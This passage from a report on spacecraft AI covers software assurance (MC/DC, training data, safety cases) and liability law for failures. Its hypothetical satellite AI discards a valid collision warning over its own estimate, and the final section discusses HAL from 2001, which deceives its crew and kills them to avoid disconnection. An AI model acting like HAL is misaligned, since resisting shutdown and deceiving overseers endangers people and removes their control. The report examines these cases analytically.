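Independent reviewers could have found the clause missing from Mars Polar Lander's software document simply by comparing two documents. A network is harder to review. If reviewers test it on the developer's own pictures, they will miss the same faults the developer missed. A contract could require more: "The independent reviewers shall test the detector on at least 1,000 labelled pictures that the developer has never seen." The reviewers should also limit how often they use these pictures, because a developer that retrains the network after every failed test will gradually fit it to them, even without seeing them.

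### Crew override

For crewed landers, NASA adds human-rating rules. One of them, crew override, requires a way for the crew to take over from higher-level automation, as long as switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe.

NASA's *Autonomous Operation*, by contrast, covers the requirement that a crewed spacecraft be able to perform vital functions without help from Earth, and the guidance adds that the crew may be absent or incapacitated. The lander must therefore be able to avoid a boulder with nobody at the controls, but a pilot who disagrees must still be able to overrule it. SWE-134 also requires at least two independent actions for an override, which protects against an accidental touch but takes time. Simulated landings with real pilots should show whether they can complete both actions in the last seconds.

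A pilot also needs information that does not depend on the automatic system's software. NASA's *Single Failure Tolerance* warns that manual control may fail along with the automatic system if both use the same faulty software. If the pilot's display shows only the network's hazard map, it will not show a boulder that the network missed. A window or an unprocessed camera picture would let the pilot check for boulders without relying on the map.

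The same guidance calls common-mode failure, in which identical software fails on several computers at once, the most insidious failure. For example, three computers running the same neural network would all miss the same boulder. NASA's first preference is a different system that fully controls the hazard. Its second is a way to recover before the catastrophe. A restart that takes 45 seconds would not qualify if touchdown were 20 seconds away. The last option is to accept the risk through a formal variance for a specific hazard, since NASA does not approve general variances.

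### Testing a decision with three conditions

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests exercise. Statement coverage counts the statements that run. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the lander's conventional software approves a site under this rule:

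approve = A and (B or C)

- A means that the network has found no hazard.
- B means that the laser scanner shows flat ground.
- C means that the onboard map shows flat ground.

Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A | B | C | Approve? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes | Starting point |
| 2 | False | True | False | No | Differs from test 1 only in A, so A matters |
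| 3 | True | False | False | No | Differs from test 1 only in B, so B matters |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes | Differs from test 3 only in C, so C matters |

Tests 1 and 2 alone give full decision coverage. If a programmer forgot the map and wrote "A and B", the software would pass both tests but fail test 4. MC/DC can miss errors too. If the programmer wrote "B or C, but not both", the software would pass all four tests but reject a site that the laser and the map both show to be flat.

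NASA's directive requires 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for safety-critical components, but allows less if the developer gives a technically acceptable reason or shows through a risk assessment that the extra coverage would not be worth its cost. ECSS requires full MC/DC only for category A software. For category B, it requires full statement and decision coverage, and the customer and developer agree on the level of MC/DC. For categories C and D, they agree on the levels of all three. Under either set of rules, software whose failure could cause the loss of an uncrewed lander can fly without full MC/DC.

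### Full coverage with two inputs

The code that runs a network is short and repetitive. It multiplies inputs by stored numbers, adds the results and, in many networks, replaces negative sums with zero. A deliberately tiny network shows the problem. Its only input is s, the length of a rock's shadow in pixels:

first unit = max(0, s − 2)

second unit = max(0, s − 6)

score = first unit − 2 × second unit

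The network reports a hazard if the score is above 1.

| Shadow | First unit | Second unit | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| 5 pixels | 3 | 0 | 3 | Hazard |
| 7 pixels | 5 | 1 | 3 | Hazard |
| 12 pixels | 10 | 6 | −2 | Safe |

The same code usually calculates every unit, so the first two inputs run every statement and take every decision both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so they also achieve full MC/DC. The network gives sensible answers to both inputs but classifies the rock with the longest shadow as safe. Training could produce such a network if none of the example pictures contained a shadow longer than 8 pixels, because it would not have penalised wrong answers for longer shadows.

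One possible fix is to count the network's units instead of lines of code and require tests that switch each unit on and off. Adding the third input meets that requirement, and the network still passes.

Realistic networks have far more combinations of units switched on and off. Just 100 such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, although many of these can never occur, and each picture tests only one. An untrained network with random weights runs through the same code as a trained one, so the same tests give both the same code coverage.

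MC/DC is still useful for the code around the network, such as the approval rule above. But reporting "100 percent coverage" for the whole landing system would be misleading, because the part that recognises rocks would have made that figure hardly any harder to reach.

### Data and a defined operating domain

Since the training examples determine what a network does, they need requirements of their own. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) calls the quality of training data one of the most critical factors. The ECSS handbook gives guidelines for selecting, preparing and validating data before it covers training and testing. For the hazard detector, a data requirement could be: "The training and test sets shall each contain at least 2,000 rocks with shadows longer than 8 pixels. Two people shall label every picture independently, and no stretch of ground shall appear in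 both sets." The last condition matters because a network can do well on the ground it was trained on and still do badly on new ground.

NASA also describes AI as dynamic and probabilistic, which fits some systems better than others. AIAA points out that a finished neural network controller is likely to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. However, a slightly different input can produce a drastically different answer. AIAA's description fits a detector whose parameters engineers fixed before launch, but the detector's surroundings can still change. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* lists drift among the problems that set AI apart from conventional software. For example, dust on the lens could gradually make the pictures less like the training set.

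An operating domain is the set of conditions in which the network has to work. It might cover heights of 300 to 700 metres, a Sun 10 to 60 degrees above the horizon, and a camera in good focus. Near the lunar south pole, where Athena came down, the Sun stays only a few degrees above the horizon, so that site would be outside this domain. A project that moved its landing site there would have to collect new data and repeat its tests.

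The software can check some of these limits in flight, as in the requirement "If the height, the Sun's elevation or the camera's focus is outside the operating domain, the landing software shall ignore the network's map." It cannot check for a condition that no sensor measures, such as an unfamiliar kind of rock.

Testing an entire domain takes a lot of data. Five conditions with four bands each form 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. By the calculation used for route planners, showing 99 percent detection takes 299 rocks without a miss in each combination, or 306,176 rocks in total. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cases by covering every pair of values, or every group of three, instead of every full combination. Sixteen well-chosen combinations contain every pair and require 4,784 rocks. However, tests that cover only pairs may miss an error that needs three particular conditions at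 once.

Gasperski and colleagues tried this on their detectors for space robots. The detectors passed all 21 tests that covered single values, but only 95.6 percent of the 441 that covered pairs. They cite a finding that, in conventional software, testing groups of up to six values exposes about 99 percent of defects. They leave open whether anything similar holds for networks.

### Robustness tests and the safety case

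Robustness tests apply rules about altered inputs, like the one-second shift that Gasperski and colleagues used. Under some of their 15 rules, a little noise should not change the detector's answer, but a lot of noise should raise an alarm. For the landing camera, slight blur should leave the hazard map almost unchanged, while heavy blur should make the software flag the picture as unusable. A tester who tried only slight blur might approve a network that produces a confident hazard map from an unusable picture.

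A safety case is a structured argument, based on all this evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's offshore oil industry and other fields have long used safety cases, and NASA (2025) describes its own framework for safety and mission success as "case-assured". Gasperski and colleagues base their safety case on the claims that the AI can take only limited actions and that adding it reduces the overall risk. They also list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, and mark those they have not yet answered.

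The same structure would suit the hazard detector if the network could only veto sites. The laser software would first list the sites it considers safe, and the network could remove some of them. If it removed them all, the lander would use the laser's best site. The safety case might then run as follows:

- Main claim: the lander is at least as safe with the network as without it.
- Limited actions: the network cannot approve a site that the laser software has rejected. The evidence is a proof or an MC/DC test of the conventional code.
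- Lower risk: the network removes more dangerous sites than safe ones. The evidence is the test results across the operating domain.
- Defeater: the laser and the network may miss the same rocks. The answer is a test on small, dark rocks that are difficult for both.
- Defeater: avoiding vetoed sites may use too much fuel. The answer is a limit on how far the lander may divert.

A known weakness of safety cases is that people can write them to support a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Written defeaters help only if someone outside the project is free to add to them.

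### Rules from aviation and for launches

Civil aviation has gone further than the space industry in writing standards for software built with machine learning. Two industry standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been jointly developing one called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It was still a draft in 2025, after several publication delays. Publication would not make it binding. An aviation regulator would have to accept it as a way of meeting its rules, and a spacecraft developer would have to follow it only if a contract required it.

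The drafts concentrate on networks that engineers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. This fits the hazard detector but not LeLaR, which learned by trial and error. The work has already influenced the space industry, since a draft of the ECSS handbook (2023) included a development life cycle from an earlier SAE and EUROCAE report.

In a 2021 NASA talk, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat goes through an early document from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator. The document's main parts were an analysis of trustworthiness, "learning assurance" for the data and training, explainability, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. It covered only Level 1 applications, which assist people, so a detector that steers a lander by itself would need more than this guidance.

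AIAA's paper questions how much of aviation's method is worth copying because, it argues, some required procedures take considerable effort without showing that an autonomous system is safe. It proposes judging each procedure by its "return on assurance", the confidence gained for the effort. It also recommends flying a basic version early and correcting the requirements afterwards, because they are never right at the start. That is good advice for a company with many similar satellites, but a one-off lander flies only once, so its developers have to make most of the corrections in simulation.

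US law has one binding rule on spacecraft computing, 14 CFR 450.141, which applies to companies that need a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licence for launch or re-entry. The company must identify software and data that could endanger the public, rate how critical each item is, and write complete and correct safety requirements for it. It must verify those requirements by methods suited to the item's criticality. Testers from outside the development organisation must help test safety-critical items. Nobody may approve their own work, and the company must be able to trace each requirement to its verification evidence.

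The rule does not prescribe MC/DC or mention neural networks, so a company can propose other evidence. Because the rule protects the public rather than the mission, it would cover a detector that guides a returning rocket stage towards a landing pad near a town, but not the same detector on a Moon lander. An executive order of August 2025 directed the Transportation Department to reconsider this whole part of the regulations, so a developer should check the current wording before applying for a licence. NASA also uses the rule, and its *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions Checklist* lists it beside the agency's own directive and assurance standard.

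### Is a box of conventional software enough?

Gasperski and colleagues state that NASA's and ECSS's standards for safety-related software do not account for machine learning. NASA merged one of the standards they list into NASA-STD-8739.8 in 2020, but their objection applies equally to the successor. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of neural networks in high-assurance systems that similarly concluded that traditional verification and validation are insufficient for them. The failures of code coverage and traceability support this view.

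Others think the existing standards can work if conventional software limits what the network can do. Proving a complex network safe may be impossible, so AIAA suggests pairing it with a simpler runtime assurance system. Developers would then base the safety proof on the simpler system, and certification might become feasible. ECSS (2024) notes that an AI function is always part of a complete system, and its handbook places learned models inside a "safety cage". Developers already have a reason to use this design, because an approved safeguard moves the network down a criticality category.

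The second view is convincing for a controller like LeLaR's, whose commands ordinary code can check, but weaker for a hazard detector. If the network misses a boulder, its map shows clear ground there. A program that checks only the map cannot detect the error, so the safeguard has to examine the ground itself.

With the veto design, adding the network reduces the number of dangerous sites that are approved. Suppose the laser software alone wrongly approves 100 of 10,000 dangerous sites, and the network vetoes 95 percent of dangerous sites. If their errors are independent, only 5 get past both. If the same rocks are difficult for both and the network catches only half of the 100, 50 get past.

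The argument fails if the project starts to depend on the network. Managers might see the figure of 5 and choose a cheaper laser that misses 500 dangerous sites, expecting the network to catch most of them. If the laser's and network's errors were independent, 25 would remain, but if the network caught only half, 250 would, which is worse than the original laser alone. The laser would no longer be an adequate safeguard, so the network should move back up to category B. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues describe earlier research that similarly concluded that software for diagnosing faults during flight can add a layer of safety but cannot replace verification and certification.

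The existing standards therefore work reasonably well for a network the lander could do without. If the lander needs the network to land safely, the evidence has to cover the network itself. Most of NASA's and ECSS's specific advice on training data and learned models is in handbooks, so a customer who wants to rely on it has to write it into the contract.

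## Who answers for a failure: treaties, contracts and product liability

Contracts settle who pays for most spacecraft failures, and they can make engineering standards binding. Treaties matter when a spacecraft harms another country or its people, and European product law matters when a defective product harms a private individual.

| Source of law | Who can claim | Against whom | For what loss | Standard |
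|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space treaties, damage on Earth or to aircraft | A state | The launching states | Death, injury, damage to property | None, because liability is absolute |
| Space treaties, damage in space | A state | The launching states | Another state's spacecraft, and people or property on board | Fault, which the treaties do not define |
| Contract | A party to the contract | The other party | Whatever the contract does not exclude | Whatever the contract sets |
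| EU Product Liability Directive | A private individual | The manufacturer, or sometimes the importer | Death, injury, damage to private property and data | A defective product, without proof of fault |

### Liability between states

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments answerable for what their companies do in space. Under Article VI, each state must authorise and continuously supervise its companies' activities (United Nations, 2008). Under Article VII, a launching state is liable for damage to other states and their people. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that Article VII does not explicitly require fault.

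The Liability Convention of 1972 added a fault requirement for damage in space. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's government only has to show that the space object caused the damage. In space, a state is liable for damage to another state's spacecraft only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. Chatzipanagiotis (2020) explains in *Whose Fault Is It?* that the rules differ because people on the ground take no part in a hazardous activity, whereas two states with satellites in orbit have accepted similar risks.

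A spacecraft can have several launching states, because the term covers a state that launches the craft, one that pays another to launch it, and one whose territory or facility is used for the launch. The Convention does not cover harm to a launching state's own nationals, or to foreigners taking part in the craft's operation. It also provides no claim when a craft destroys only itself, which excludes nearly every failure described so far.

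States have hardly used the Convention. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed C$6 million, and the *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) describes this as the only claim anyone had made under the Convention. That claim concerned damage on the ground. The 2009 collision, in which a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one, led to no claim, so the fault rule for damage in space had never been tested.

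### A valid warning that the software rejects

Suppose a company in country A operates a satellite whose onboard AI plans its manoeuvres. A tracking service warns of a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will collide in 24 hours with a $200 million satellite from country B. The AI finds that the warning conflicts with its own estimate of the satellite's orbit and discards the warning as faulty. But the error is in the AI's estimate, and the collision destroys both satellites.

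The company in B cannot claim under the Convention, but its government can. The government has a year to present the claim through diplomatic channels. If a further year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a three-member Claims Commission. Appointing a chairman can take six months and the decision another year, so the process could last about three and a half years. The commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed otherwise. The company could sue in A's courts instead, but B's government could not present a claim for the same damage while that suit was under way.

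B also has to prove causation. Kerr, in *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)*, points out that the Convention does not define "caused by". In this case, the physics helps B. A small push along a satellite's orbit changes the time it takes to go round, so the satellite drifts steadily away from where it would have been:

drift ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

3 × 0.01 metres per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2,600 metres

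Changing the speed of A's satellite by one centimetre per second when the warning arrived would have moved it about 2.6 km by the time of the predicted collision, probably far enough to miss. The cause of later damage would be harder to prove. Kerr notes that if a fragment hit a third satellite, it would be unclear whether the fragment still counted as part of the original space object.

That leaves fault. A formula from American negligence law, which a Claims Commission would not have to follow, gives a sense of what was reasonable. A person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm:

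cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of loss

Here the expected harm is 0.001 × $200 million, or $200,000. If the manoeuvre would have cost $5,000 in fuel and working time, a human operator who read the warning and did nothing would have been negligent. If the warning had put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would have been $2,000, and doing nothing would have been reasonable even though the satellites then collided.

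A's company made the human decision in this case before the warning arrived, when it allowed the software to discard warnings based on its own estimate. Nobody read this warning and decided to ignore it. A requirement could have prevented this: "The software shall not discard a warning from the approved tracking service unless an operator confirms that the warning is wrong. If no operator replies in time, the software shall carry out a manoeuvre that is safe under both orbit estimates." To test this requirement, engineers would send the software valid warnings that contradict its estimate.

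### Standards and test records as evidence

If A's company ignored a written requirement, that would be strong evidence of fault. According to Chatzipanagiotis, non-binding codes, national rules, private standards and industry practice can all help to show what was reasonable. NASA and ECSS standards could therefore be evidence against A's company. Chatzipanagiotis also cautions that competition may lead companies to adopt less safe practices than they should.

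| What the records show | What B could argue | A's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement for warnings that contradict the estimate | The company overlooked a foreseeable danger | Other operators had no such requirement either |
| A requirement, but no test | The company did not check its own safeguard | Another test covered the same behaviour |
| A failed test, followed by launch | The company knew of the danger | It repaired the fault and repeated the test |
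| Passed tests and an independent review | The tests left out realistic cases | The company took reasonable care |
| A flight log showing the discarded warning | The software caused the collision | The warning came too late to act on |

Following common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by operating it without a working radio receiver, although many tugs had none. A satellite that discards a warning is in some ways a worse case, because its owner has already paid for the equipment that could have saved it.

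Good records can also hurt the company that keeps them. If an engineer writes "contradictory warnings not tested", that note becomes B's best evidence. Keeping no record is hardly safer, because B could then argue that nobody had considered the danger, and the engineers would lose a chance to correct it.

B's task would be easier at sea. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) works through an imaginary collision in which an uncrewed ship loses contact with its remote operator and switches to an AI collision-avoidance system. The AI passes the wrong inputs to the ship's other systems. The crew of the other vessel expect the ship to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, but it doesn't. Investigators can compare the AI's behaviour with those rules. Satellites have no equivalent set of internationally accepted traffic rules, so B has to establish what A should have done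 before it can show that A failed to do it.

### Competing views of fault

Legal writers disagree about whether the existing concept of fault works for autonomous systems. Martin and Freeland ask how anyone could define and prove it. *Space AI* (2025) notes that international law does not set out how to judge fault when an accident results from a model's error or from conditions unlike its training data. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI in orbit*, goes further and describes a "near-total erosion" of fault, partly because even a network's creators may be unable to explain its decisions.

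Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, fears that a state might unfairly escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so the state itself breached no standard of care. Another state might unfairly have to pay merely because the launch took place on its territory, although it had no control over the AI. Li proposes widening the definition of a launching state and setting standards of care specifically for AI.

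Chatzipanagiotis thinks the existing rule can do more. He proposes human behaviour as a minimum standard, so there is fault if the AI causes damage that a reasonable human operating a conventional spacecraft would most likely have avoided. Otherwise, fault depends on whether the operator took all reasonable measures against foreseeable damage.

B does not need to explain every number in A's network to show that A's company released software that could discard valid warnings, so the claim that fault is disappearing seems exaggerated. People chose the training data, the tests and the limits on what the software could do, which makes it hard to argue that an autonomous act is nobody's fault. The Convention covers fault by people for whom the state is responsible, and the Outer Space Treaty makes the state responsible for its companies' activities.

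Liability is harder to decide when the developer was careful. Suppose A's company tested the AI on 10,000 realistic warnings, many of which contradicted its orbit estimate. The AI handled every one correctly, and independent reviewers approved the results. In orbit, the AI then rejected a valid warning, and nobody can determine why. If fault means failing to take reasonable measures, A may owe nothing. Under the human minimum, A would still be liable, because a competent operator would have moved the satellite.

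Chatzipanagiotis defends the human minimum because the Convention exists to compensate victims. The minimum also stops a company from lowering its standard of care by replacing a person with a machine. But it comes close to liability without fault, and it gives no guidance on tasks beyond human ability. If software has to coordinate thousands of satellites within seconds, there is no human performance to compare it with. Chatzipanagiotis acknowledges this limit and, like Li, wants clearer standards. He favours international safety standards based on performance, and says that even non-binding rules would help.

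AI complicates liability less when the damage is on the ground. Li wants to reconsider absolute liability in light of AI's autonomy, but also cites Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden, who see no particular problem with applying it to autonomous craft. Their view is more persuasive, because someone whose house is hit by a falling satellite is equally innocent whether a person or an AI was steering it.

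### Cross-waivers in American launches

The companies involved in a launch usually cannot sue each other for this kind of loss. Under a cross-waiver, each party gives up its claims against the others and bears its own losses. American law makes this a condition of every launch or re-entry licence. The regulation, eCFR's *Reciprocal waiver of claims requirements*, extends the waivers to contractors, subcontractors and customers, and applies "regardless of fault", except for wilful misconduct. The FAA's *Reciprocal Waiver of Claims Requirements* (2024) gives companies guidance on the agreements.

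If a faulty guidance program destroys a rocket and the $200 million satellite on top, the waiver prevents the launch company and the customer from recovering their losses from each other. It also protects the program's supplier if the supplier is one of the launch company's subcontractors. But it does not bind a stranger whose house the wreckage hits.

For such outsiders, the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires the licence holder to have insurance or enough money to cover the maximum probable loss. It caps the required amount at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for damage to government property. The regulation refers to a scheme under which the government can pay up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, for third-party claims above the insured amount.

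Congress introduced compulsory waivers in 1988 because launch companies could not buy enough insurance and the industry was close to shutting down. Waivers prevent long lawsuits, and each owner can insure its own property. But a careless software supplier may never pay for the satellite it destroys. Customers can still refuse to hire the supplier again, and insurers can charge more, but only if they find out what went wrong.

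The compulsory waiver covers only activities under the launch or re-entry licence. If an AI fails after months in orbit, the satellite contract normally determines who pays. These contracts often contain their own waivers, so the result may be the same.

### Intelsat and Martin Marietta

The best-known American lawsuit over a failed launch tested the limits of such terms. In August 1987, Martin Marietta agreed to launch two communications satellites for Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. At the first launch, on 14 March 1990, a wiring mistake by Martin Marietta prevented the satellite and its booster from separating from the rocket. Intelsat could free the satellite only by leaving the booster behind, which stranded the satellite in a useless orbit.

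Intelsat had paid about $112 million for the launch, and experts thought a rescue might cost another $90 million. It had agreed in the contract to insure its property but had not, according to *Martin Marietta Corp. v. Intelsat* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 1991). Martin Marietta asked the court to declare that it owed nothing. Intelsat responded with four claims and sought $400 million.

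The district court dismissed all four claims, and Intelsat appealed. The Fourth Circuit decided the appeal in *Martin Marietta Corporation v. International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1993), which it issued in October 1992 and amended the following May.

| Claim | District court | Fourth Circuit | Reason on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Dismissed | Still dismissed | Two sophisticated parties owed each other only the duties in their contract |
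| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | Still dismissed | The contract created no duty of care over such statements |
| Gross negligence | Dismissed | Revived | Maryland law did not let a party waive liability for it |
| Breach of contract | Dismissed | Revived | The contract was ambiguous about the available remedies |

The two revived claims could proceed, but Intelsat had not yet proved either. The contract required Martin Marietta to make its "best efforts", defined as the work of a reasonable, prudent manufacturer and launch provider. At a trial, engineering standards and test records could therefore have shown whether the company had met that duty. One clause seemed to make a replacement launch the only remedy, while another excluded lost profits and capped liability at the price of the launch. The court thought it unclear how the two clauses applied together. If the cap applied,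 Intelsat could have recovered at most about $112 million, or 28 percent of what it sought.

*Spacecraft Failure-Related Litigation in the United States* (Meredith, 1995) reports that the parties settled in 1993 before trial, partly because Martin Marietta had bought a company that was building other satellites for Intelsat. The courts therefore never decided whether the wiring mistake was gross negligence, which roughly means reckless disregard and is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence.

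A claim for gross negligence might be harder to bring today. The parties in the Fourth Circuit case signed their contract before the waiver law of 1988, but the court also said it found no intention in that law to protect companies from their own gross negligence. The current regulation requires waivers regardless of fault, except for wilful misconduct. A defendant could therefore argue that the waiver covers a reckless launch unless the misconduct was deliberate. The question remains open, because an owner could cite the Fourth Circuit's reading of the law in reply.

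### Why few failures reach a court

Meredith counted more than 20 commercial launch failures with an American connection between 1965 and 1995, but only a handful of lawsuits over them. Owners often had insurance, and insurers preferred raising premiums to suing companies that might also be their customers. Lawsuits were slow and expensive and could reveal embarrassing details. Many contracts also sent disputes to private arbitration.

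If an insurer sues, a waiver signed by the satellite's owner may block the claim. In 1984 a rocket stage failed and left the Westar VI satellite in a useless orbit. After paying $105 million, the insurers sued McDonnell Douglas, which had supplied the stage, and two subcontractors. A California appeals court held that the waiver in the purchase contract protected all three. It also refused to apply strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defective product without proof of negligence, because the case involved only a business loss. A supplier of flight software could probably rely on the same reasoning if its customer's contract contained a similar waiver.

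In another case described by Meredith, Intelsat lost a satellite during launch, and its insurer refused to pay, partly because Intelsat had added equipment after taking out the policy. Experts testified that the addition had raised the risk by no more than a tenth of a percent. The parties settled while the jury was deciding whether that was a material change. An insurer could raise the same objection if an operator retrained its satellite's neural network without telling the insurer. A sensible policy would specify which software changes need approval and which tests the operator must repeat.

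### Starliner, 2019: the wrong clock and a second flight

A contract can also make the developer pay without a lawsuit. On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station on an uncrewed test flight. The capsule's conventional software was supposed to set its mission clock from the rocket's, but it read the rocket's clock too early, before the final countdown, so the capsule's clock was about 11 hours wrong.

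After Starliner separated from the rocket, its software followed the schedule for the wrong stage of the mission. It fired the small thrusters repeatedly to hold a precise attitude and missed the engine burn that should have put the capsule into its planned orbit. Radio problems delayed commands from the ground. Controllers saved the capsule, but it had used too much propellant to reach the station and landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

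While the capsule was in orbit, engineers found a second error. The software had the wrong thruster settings for disposing of the service module, which Starliner drops before re-entry. The module could have struck the capsule after separating. The team sent up a correction shortly before landing.

Boeing had tested the mission in pieces because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, its programme manager, John Mulholland, explained in February 2020. The joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated. The missed burn was due about 15 minutes later, so a slightly longer test would have exposed the wrong clock. The tests relevant to the second error used a substitute for the service module's thruster controller that did not match the real one.

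A suitable requirement for the clock would be "Starliner shall accept the rocket's time only after the final countdown has begun, and shall check it against a second source before separation." A joint NASA and Boeing team completed its review in July 2020 with 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. It called for a complete test run before each flight, using as much flight hardware as possible. It also asked Boeing to check that tests covered every software requirement with more than one logical condition, the kind of logic MC/DC is meant to test. NASA officials conceded that the agency should have watched Boeing's software work more closely.

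NASA was paying a fixed price for the capsule's development. Boeing recorded a $410 million charge in its 2019 accounts, mainly to allow for another uncrewed flight, and later said it would repeat the test flight at no cost to the government. The repeat flight reached the station in May 2022. Nobody had to prove negligence, because under a fixed price the developer normally bears the cost of redoing the work. A fixed price gives the company a strong reason to avoid failure, but it can also tempt the company to save money on tests, even though the 25-hour test would have cost a tiny fraction of $410 million.

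### Software as a product in European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states implement through national law, applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or separately. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

The injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from later updates under its control, which would matter for a satellite that receives new software in orbit.

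Two provisions deal with the difficulty of proving what happened inside a complex system. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in certain cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
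- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
- The case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can try to disprove the presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The last presumption partly answers the objection that nobody can explain a neural network's decisions, because the manufacturer then has to produce evidence that its product was safe.

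The loss of a commercial satellite would still probably fall outside the directive. Only natural persons can receive compensation, and a satellite operator is almost always a company. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Finally, it excludes damage to the defective product itself, so a satellite destroyed by its own software would not qualify even if a private person owned it.

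| Loss from faulty spacecraft software | Probably covered? |
|---|---|
| A company's satellite fails in orbit | No |
| It collides with another company's satellite | No |
| Falling debris injures someone in the EU | Yes, if the product was on the EU market |
| Falling debris destroys a family's house in the EU | Yes, on the same condition |
| A faulty satellite interrupts a company's business | No |

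The directive lets an injured person or their family sue the manufacturer themselves. They may also be compensated under the Liability Convention, but only if their government chooses to bring a claim.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault, but abandoned it in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* reports. A company that loses a satellite must therefore rely on its contracts, its insurance and the ordinary negligence law of the relevant country.

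### The reach of the AI Act and the Space Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies develop and supply AI, but does not create a general right to compensation. It can apply to a company outside the EU if the company sells an AI system there or the system's output is used there. It excludes systems exclusively for military or defence purposes and those built and used solely for scientific research. A science probe's onboard AI might qualify for the research exception, but a commercial satellite's would not.

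The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines partly by listing uses. The list includes AI that serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, so a system that keeps a satellite communications network running might count. It does not include spacecraft navigation or collision avoidance, and most onboard AI probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

The EU Space Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2025, would regulate spacecraft directly. It would set rules on safety, resilience and environmental impact for European operators and for foreign operators that serve the European market. Operators would have to subscribe to a collision-warning service, for example. If the European Parliament and the Council adopt the rules, they would apply from 2030. A binding duty to respond to warnings would give B a much clearer standard for judging A's conduct,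 though the Act would not replace the Liability Convention.

### Could the computer itself be to blame?

None of these laws treats the AI as a defendant. In his 1997 essay *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered whether a computer could deserve blame. HAL controls a spacecraft in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It predicts that an antenna part will fail, but the crew examine it and find nothing wrong. They discuss disconnecting HAL, which discovers their plan and kills all but one of them.

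Dennett argues that a computer could in principle be morally responsible. Blame for murder requires a guilty mind, which he says requires higher-order intentionality, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs and those of others. HAL seems to have this, since it works out what the crew intend and deceives them. Dennett credits the chess computer Deep Blue with its winning moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov, whom its designers could not have beaten themselves. He sees no reason in principle why a more capable machine could not also deserve blame.

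HAL's designers built it to report information accurately, but it had orders to hide the mission's true purpose from the crew. Dennett considers whether this conflict, together with the threat of disconnection, might reduce HAL's guilt, as similar pressures might reduce a person's.

The spacecraft AI in this report does not come close to meeting Dennett's conditions. LeLaR's network converts 39 numbers into three wheel commands and has no beliefs about anyone's intentions. Even for a machine like HAL, moral blame and legal liability would serve different purposes. A state or company can pay compensation, hand over test records and change how it builds the next spacecraft, whereas a computer has no money and switching it off would not compensate the victims.

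The Liability Convention would probably not help the families of HAL's victims, because it does not cover harm to nationals of the launching state or to foreigners who take part in the spacecraft's operation. The families would need to claim under national law, where HAL's defence could become their best evidence against the people who built and instructed it, because people gave it the conflicting orders and did not test what it would do.
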